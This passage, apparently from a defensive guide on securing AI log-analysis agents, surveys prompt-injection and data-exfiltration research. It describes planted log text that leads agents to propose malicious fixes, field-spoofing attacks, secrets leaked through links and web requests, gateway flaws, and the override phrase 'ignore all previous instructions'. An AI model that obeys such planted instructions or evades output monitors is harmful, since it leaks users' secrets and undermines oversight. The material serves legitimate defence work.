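*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than lighter defences, partly because the model has to write a program instead of a single tool call.

Some of the 2026 designs are meant to restrict agents less. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets a model keep its tools after reading untrusted data, and uses the labels to block only the calls that would break a policy. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the program before it runs.

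### Marking untrusted text for the model

A simpler method is to mark untrusted text and rely on the model not to follow instructions in it. "Spotlighting" puts markers around the text or encodes it to distinguish it from instructions, and "sandwich prompting" repeats the user's request after it. Both are easy to add to an existing agent, but neither stops a tool call if the model follows the planted instructions anyway. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, labelling log fields as untrusted did little to protect summaries from the most effective planted text.

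Models also misread where one field ends and the next begins. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that plant text resembling the punctuation between fields, so that a model takes part of a stranger's comment for a separate, trusted field. Ordinary software would have read these records correctly. Across six models, the attack worked 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on JSON records, and it could work even when the software had escaped the punctuation. Defences that stopped more than 99% of ordinary planted instructions let through up to half of these attacks.

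Software for a log agent therefore has to keep the labels outside the log text and check them itself. The markers and warnings that Manivannan and Alharthi recommend would be weak protection on their own. Their length limit would help more, because code enforces it however the model interprets the text.

### Removing visitors' words from the log

AIOps, short for AI for IT operations, means using AI to find and repair faults. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, describes the most thorough attack on AIOps agents. The attack program explores a website's public pages, then sends requests designed to fail, with planted text in the fields a visitor can alter. The text gives a false explanation of the fault and a harmful "fix". The failed requests also set off the alert that makes the agent start investigating.

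The researchers ran 180 trials with three test applications, two kinds of agent and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In 90% of them, the agent proposed the attacker's fix, such as installing software from a malicious source or returning to a version with a known security hole. These agents could run commands, but the attack counted as successful if the agent only recommended the fix, which a read-only agent can also do. The attack was least effective on a hotel booking system whose records contained only the addresses of visitors' requests, because encoding those addresses garbled the attacker's text.

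Ten standard injection phrases like "ignore all previous instructions" never worked in the same setting. Pasquini and colleagues posted the first version of the study in August 2025, and current models would probably resist more of the study's attacks.

Their defence, AIOpsShield, removes visitors' words before the agent reads the log:

1. Before the agent goes into service, the attack program runs against the company's own application with a unique harmless string in place of the planted text.
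2. Software searches the logs for that string. Every field that contains it is one that outsiders can write to.
3. A model writes a template for each type of entry, which separates the program's fixed words from the visitor's.
4. When the agent later queries the log, software replaces the visitor's part with a placeholder such as `User#12`. The same text always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still tell that one visitor caused 400 errors.

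None of the original attacks worked against agents with AIOpsShield. The defence also had little effect on their ordinary work. An agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs on simulated faults with it, compared with 18 of 36 without it.

That test of usefulness is weaker than it looks, because its 12 tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and visitors' input caused neither. The agent also failed five of the tasks every time, with or without the defence, so those five couldn't have revealed any harm. If the shop's search program crashed whenever a search contained an apostrophe, the agent would receive a list of placeholders and couldn't find the pattern, though an engineer could still open the original entries.

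AIOpsShield also protects only the fields it found during setup. If developers add a new error message, visitors' words in that message will get through until someone runs the setup again. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that people check the templates, since the model may write one that fails on unusual input. They argue that the company has the advantage because, unlike most attackers, it can read its own source code.

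In Anna's case, the method would replace the planted username with a placeholder, so the agent would never receive the instructions. Her session identifier would stay visible because the method detects text from outsiders, not secrets.

### Where labels fail

#### Almost everything becomes untrusted

One untrusted entry makes a whole set of search results untrusted. If 1% of entries, spread at random, contain a visitor's free text, a search that returns 200 entries has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of including at least one of them and making the context untrusted. In a web server's access log, every entry has a request line containing text supplied by the visitor, so any search that returns entries would make the context untrusted.

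*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion" and notes that a label is useless if it applies to everything. It suggests that signed documents from a known author could keep a trusted label. A company could do this for its own repair manuals, but not for visitors' searches.

The rule limits a log agent less than it would limit an office assistant. A log agent that has read untrusted text may still search the logs and report to engineers who are entitled to read them, which is most of its work. It must ask before looking up an error message on the web or copying log lines into a supplier's support case. If it had to ask every few minutes, engineers would soon approve its requests without reading them.

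The confidentiality labels may cause more trouble, because a report that draws on five logs can go only to people who are allowed to read all five. That could exclude the manager who asked for it.

#### One message can have several authors

Labelling works best when a program writes each value to its own field. In an error message, a visitor's input often appears inside the developer's sentence, and a database error that repeats the input may follow. Software that can't separate these parts has to label the whole message as untrusted. Templates like AIOpsShield's can separate them, but only for messages whose layout somebody has already recorded.

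A system can also lose track of where text came from before the text reaches the log. Suppose a customer enters an instruction as their display name in March, and a nightly billing program logs the name in October. No visitor made a request that night, and the company's own program wrote the entry. Unless the customer database recorded who wrote the name, it will appear in the log as the company's text.

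#### Labels disappear in summaries

Agents often hand work to other agents, and a summary passed along as ordinary text carries no labels. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each used CaMeL. A user asked them to send a summary of job applications to a colleague, Julie. The first agent coordinated the work, the second read the applications from a database that contained a planted instruction, and the third sent messages. The first agent included the summary in its request to the third, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program that sent the data to both Julie and the attacker. Planted text could reach Cursor in a similar way through Sentry's analysis agent.

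All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL in their larger test worked this way. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output, and the data keeps its tags. None of the 949 attempts on each of the five models succeeded. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

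A single agent can also lose labels when it condenses a long investigation or saves notes for next time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which saved notes kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Storing a label with each note prevented the resulting unauthorised actions. Shah and Kathrotia also recommend summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, so that one visitor's search doesn't make the whole summary untrusted.

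Outsiders can write fake labels too. In another test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a simple check relied on provenance information inside the tool's output, and a single planted line defeated it in most of the runs it should have flagged. The agent's software should attach the label itself when a tool returns its results, and ignore anything in the text that looks like a label.

#### Leaks through the agent's choices

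A label on a value doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's actions. In the letter-by-letter leak from Claude, for example, the order of its requests revealed the user's name. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover such leaks, because blocking them all would prevent most useful work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that attackers can make these leaks efficient, and offers a stricter guarantee that covers them.

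*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool meant to trace this sort of influence, along with paraphrases and text that returns from an agent's memory in a later session. In a test of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint found substantially more of these connections than FIDES. It works on records of what an agent has already done, so it can help a company trace a leak but not stop one in progress.

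## Checking what the agent sends out

To stop a leak in progress, a company has to inspect the agent's messages and requests before they leave. This is the main purpose of output monitoring, which also includes checking what an agent has already sent and reporting any leaks.

Redaction works on log entries before the model reads them, so it also keeps secrets from the model's provider. An output check runs after the provider has received everything the agent read, but it can take into account where the output is going, which a redaction filter can't. Anna's session identifier does little harm in a report to an engineer who can open the log anyway, but if it appears in a link to a stranger's website, someone is almost certainly stealing it. An audit record such as AWS's journal differs from both because people read it only afterwards.

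### Where the checks go

| Output | When to check it | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to the engineer | Before a program displays it | The text, and the full address behind every link and image |
| Tool call | Before the tool runs | Every argument, including search terms |
| Web request | As it leaves the company's network | The real destination, after any redirects |
| Ticket, email or chat message | Before the software posts it | The text, and who will be able to read it |
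| Saved transcript | Whenever a program displays it | The links and images again |

A company that checks only the final answer will miss anything the agent sends during its investigation.

Cisco's *Block secret exfiltration from Cursor* describes a check on tool calls that Cisco's software runs just before Cursor executes a command. In its example, a user tells the agent to send the contents of `.env`, a file where developers often keep credentials, to an outside address. One rule detects that the command reads a secret file, and another that it sends the contents outside the company. Cursor then asks the user to approve or deny the command.

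### Recognising a secret on its way out

The simplest method is to scan each output for known secret formats, using the same kinds of detectors as redaction. This catches an AWS key pasted into a ticket, for example. But a password that got past the redaction filter will probably also get past an output scan that uses the same patterns. Pattern scans can also miss altered or encoded secrets.

Software can also compare each output with the log text that the agent has read. It might list every long string of mixed letters and digits in the query results, then look for those strings in anything addressed to an outsider. The rule is too crude for redaction, because it would remove the request identifiers that the agent needs to trace a fault. It does less harm when applied to outputs, since an agent rarely has a good reason to put an internal identifier into another company's web address. The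 rule would have caught `EXAMPLE-7f3a` in the link that exposed Anna's session, although few secret scanners have a pattern for the shop's identifiers. It would miss a password made of ordinary words. The list would itself contain secrets, so the software should keep it only in memory and discard it when the investigation ends.

A second model can review the output for problems that are hard to write rules for, such as a password in the middle of a sentence or a "help page" that has nothing to do with the fault. But an outsider who plants instructions for the agent may be able to mislead the reviewer too, because it reads text those instructions may have shaped, and sometimes the instructions themselves.

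### Limiting where the agent can send

An allowlist is a list of addresses to which the agent may send requests. Software outside the agent blocks requests to any other address. It doesn't need to recognise the secret in a request, so disguising the secret doesn't help an attacker.

The software that enforces the list has to run where the agent can't change it, because planted text could lead the agent to try. NVIDIA documents a system in which a separate gateway controls the agent's connections, and an operator can approve a new destination while the agent is running.

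An allowlist on the agent's machine doesn't cover links and images in the agent's answer, because the engineer's browser loads them. The program that displays answers therefore needs its own list of permitted addresses.

A permitted website can also pass data to an attacker, for example if it redirects visitors to an address the attacker chose or if the attacker has broken into it. If the list permits a public ticket system, the agent can post a secret there for anyone to read.

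The software that enforces the list may have flaws. SC Media describes one that Tenet found in Anthropic's Claude Desktop. An attacker could take an access token from their own environment, where the network rules were looser, and put it in a document. When a victim asked Claude to analyse the document, the network gateway accepted the attacker's token and let data out, even though the victim had turned on network restrictions. Anthropic fixed the flaw before Tenet announced it.

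### A comparison of warnings and network limits

In *Silent Egress*, published in February 2026, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay compared giving the model instructions with limiting its network access. They gave a fake API key to an agent running a small model, qwen2.5:7b, and asked the agent to summarise a web page. Text on the page told the agent to send the key to an outside server.

The researchers placed this text in one of four parts of the page. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the researchers worded the text to get the key either in one request or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

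In 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), the agent sent a request to the attacker's server. It did so in 238 of the 240 runs where it was asked to send the key in one request and in 185 of the 240 where it was asked to send the key in pieces, though it may not have delivered the whole key in some of those 185. In 120 runs with harmless pages, it never contacted the server. The final answer looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks, so checking only the answers would have missed nearly all of them.

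The 88.1% is not an estimate for a current log agent, because the model was small, the key was already in its context, and its instructions didn't mention security. Injection results that developers published later in 2026 mostly show that stronger models are less vulnerable. Lan and colleagues had argued that they could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably.

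The comparison of defences is more useful. Each row covers 30 runs of the simplest attack:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Security policy in the model's instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Markers around the web text, with a warning | 30 | 30 |
| Policy and markers together | 17 | 17 |
| List of permitted domains | 30 | 0 |
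| Filter for suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |

More than half of the attacks succeeded even with the best combination of warnings. The allowlist blocked all of them, although the model followed the planted instructions every time.

That perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the attacker's domain was not on the list and the attacker didn't try to use a permitted one. The address filter's test was also easy, because the filter checks for words such as "collect", which appears in the attack addresses shown in the paper.

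Lan and colleagues also tested two filters that inspect the contents of a request. One blocked addresses containing words such as "password", and the other blocked random-looking values, with an entropy above 4.0 bits per character. No request got through either filter. But the agent apparently tried to send data in only 7 of 30 runs with the first filter and in none with the second, compared with all 30 without a filter. This makes the results hard to interpret, because a filter that acts after the model has produced its request shouldn't change how often the model tries.

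Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values while the entropy filter is active, but they don't explain in their description of the filter how the model would know about it. An example key in the paper has an entropy score of only about 3.8, so the filter would have let it through. It would also let through any hexadecimal session identifier.

### Asking a person first

Companies can also require a person to approve messages before the agent sends them. According to its 2025 documentation, Cursor requires approval for actions that could send out sensitive data, but generally not for reading files. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* requires confirmation before the agent makes anything visible to other people, such as a proposed code change. Requiring approval for sending but not for reading would also suit a log agent, which might run dozens of queries in an investigation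 but open only one ticket.

Asking users to approve every web request would work poorly. Lan and colleagues point out that it removes much of the benefit of an agent, and that users can't easily tell whether a request for "connectivity verification" is genuine. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment had a similar problem, and most of them approved a dangerous command.

Approving each new destination once, as NVIDIA's operators can, produces far fewer questions. The decision is also easier, because an engineer usually knows which suppliers the company uses. But one mistaken approval permits every later request to that address.

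### Fake secrets in the log

A company can plant canary tokens in its logs, as Moore did in prompts, so that an alarm goes off when someone uses one. GitGuardian's *Grafana and GitHub Breached* recommends them for detecting break-ins early, after a group called TeamPCP accessed private code at GitHub, Grafana and Mistral AI.

In the invented shop, a program could regularly log a successful login by a customer who doesn't exist, along with a fake session identifier. If anyone used that identifier on the shop's website, the site would alert the security team. Almost none of these alerts would be false, because no customer or employee has a reason to use the identifier. A secret scanner could still cause a false alert if it tests the secrets it finds by trying to log in with them.

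The alarm goes off only after the secret has left the company and somebody has tried to use it, but output checks can also search for the canary's exact value and stop the message before it leaves. If the company redacts log entries before the agent reads them, a canary in the agent's output shows that the redaction failed.

Canaries are best at detecting broad thefts. If an attacker uses planted text to request every login from the past ten minutes, the results will probably include a canary login. The attack on Anna took only one identifier from a nearby entry, so a canary probably wouldn't have detected it.

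### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows run AI agents on software projects, for example to answer bug reports or propose code changes. They apply several of these checks together, and the agent never posts its own output. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) and GitHub's *Security Architecture* describe the steps:

1. The agent runs in an isolated container and can read the project but not change it. Other containers hold the keys to the model and the tools, and pass on the agent's requests.
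2. Software blocks web requests to domains that aren't on the workflow's list.
3. To comment on a bug report, the agent calls a tool that saves the comment as a draft.
4. After the agent finishes, software masks the workflow's own secrets in the saved files.
5. A separate job has a model check the drafts for leaked secrets, malicious code and signs of prompt injection.
6. If the drafts pass, another job posts them. It has permission only for that kind of change, and software limits the number of posts and can remove web addresses.

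The agent's job never has permission to post, so planted text can't make the agent skip the later checks, but it can still influence what the draft says.

The masking in step 4 would do little for a log agent. It looks for exact copies of secrets named in the workflow's configuration, and a session identifier that the agent found in a log wouldn't be among them.

The model in step 5 might detect the identifier. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, this model returns yes or no for each type of problem, and a single yes blocks every draft. If the check breaks, GitHub also posts nothing, whereas Edge Delta's redaction lets data through. By default, the check uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misled the agent might mislead the check too.

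Projects can add a conventional scanner such as TruffleHog. In GitHub's example, the scanner reports only secrets it has verified, which generally means it has tried them and they worked. This prevents many false alarms, but the scanner could miss a database password that works only inside the company's network.

The separation doesn't help if the reviewer approves a draft from an agent that has permission to read private material and post in public. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that Noma's researchers set up such a workflow and got it to reveal private data in a public comment. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to the workflow's excessive permissions and a safeguard that the researchers could bypass with the right wording. An allowlist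 wouldn't have stopped this leak, because the comment went to GitHub itself.

### Tenet's agent-jackstop

After demonstrating its attacks, Tenet released agent-jackstop, a free set of security configurations for Cursor and Claude Code. According to Forkast, the main control is a network allowlist that blocks everything else by default. SC Media lists three more: a person must approve any command, programs that the agent starts can't read credentials, and the agent is instructed to treat tool results as untrusted.

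The first three controls don't depend on the model's judgement. The last does, and coding agents had ignored similar warnings in Tenet's own tests.

The allowlist is the most useful part for a log agent that can't run commands, because blocking access to credential files doesn't help when the secret is in the log. Tenet's general advice, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, also puts outbound restrictions first and says that they alone stop the data leak. That is true of the Datadog attack, but outbound restrictions wouldn't have prevented the Cloudflare attack, which used a connection the company had deliberately given the agent.

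Tenet told SC Media that the "real fix" is software that monitors what an agent is about to do and stops it if necessary. Tenet sells this kind of protection, but GitHub's design also checks the agent's proposed actions before carrying them out.

### A hundred false alarms for each leak

Output checks produce many false alarms, because real leaks are rare. Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 outputs a day, one of which contains a real leak. The monitor catches the leak, but also raises an alarm on 1% of the harmless outputs:

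- Real alarms: 1
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- Share of alarms that are real: 1 ÷ 101 ≈ 1%

These numbers are invented, but a 1% false-alarm rate is plausible. Gitleaks would wrongly flag about 1% of 50-line outputs if it raised false alarms as often as it did in Mishra's test on public code.

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, 101 alarms would take one person more than eight hours, a full working day. That person would soon expect every alarm to be false and might dismiss the real one. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave ten false alarms a day, but stricter rules would probably miss more leaks.

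#### Blocking or alerting

If the monitor blocks every suspicious output, it stops the leak but also withholds about 100 harmless outputs a day, including some meant for engineers handling an outage. If it only sends alerts, the engineers get their reports, but the agent has already sent out the secret by the time anyone looks.

The company can set different rules for each destination. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 outputs go to outsiders. At the same 1% rate, about three of these would cause false alarms each day, few enough for the monitor to hold every suspicious output until a person has checked it. For internal reports, the monitor could send an alert or mask the suspicious string and deliver the rest. This assumes that everyone who receives an internal report is allowed to read the logs behind it. A chat channel should count as an outside destination if some of its members aren't allowed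 to read those logs.

The monitor can safely block any output that contains a canary token without human review, because no harmless report needs one. It can also hold a request to an unlisted domain until someone approves it. A flag from a second model is weaker evidence and more often needs a person's judgement. GitHub lets projects choose whether a threat finding blocks the output or sends it for review.

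### What to do after a leak

Once the monitor finds a real leak, the company has four jobs.

If the monitor finds a secret in an outgoing message, it should hold the message and pause the agent, which might otherwise try to send the secret another way. If the agent has already put the secret in a ticket, someone should delete it from the ticket, but email notifications may have copied the text elsewhere.

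The company should **revoke the secret** without waiting for engineers to understand the cause. The shop can end Anna's session and ask her to log in again. For a database password, engineers usually create a new one, switch every program to it and then disable the old one. The company also needs to check whether anyone has used the secret and what else it gave access to, since Cursor's attacker used the first credentials to find more. If the monitor blocked the message in time, replacing the secret is less urgent but still sensible, because the model's provider has received it.

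Engineers should find the log entry that the leaked secret came from, which is quick if the agent's software records the identifier of every entry it retrieves. Without those records, they may have to search the log for the secret itself, which can save the secret in the platform's search history. They should also read the other entries that the agent retrieved. If one contains planted instructions, they need to find every other investigation that retrieved it, because those may have leaked secrets too.

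A developer has to change the line of code that logged the secret, and someone has to delete the old log entries and any copies. If the company replaces a database password without changing the code, the program will log the new password too.

### When the monitor keeps the secret

The monitor can create more copies of the secrets it is supposed to protect. An alert that quotes the suspicious text puts the secret in the security team's inbox. A queue of blocked messages can contain dozens of secrets. If a second model reviews the output, that model's provider also receives any secret in it.

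Detailed records make this worse. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should treat security failures in AI systems as a normal operating condition and keep enough records to investigate them. The monitoring it proposes covers the raw text of prompts and the outputs of tools, which would help engineers trace a leak to planted text. But for a log agent, those records would contain every log entry the agent had read. A company that stored them in full would have a second copy of the secrets, perhaps open to people who aren't allowed to read the original log.

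The monitor doesn't need to save the secret's value. It can record the type of secret, the destination, the time and the identifier of the original log entry, plus a keyed hash of the secret so that investigators can tell whether two alerts involve the same one. If the redaction filter missed the secret that the planted text targeted, engineers can still use the entry's identifier to find it in the original log, provided they have permission to read that log.
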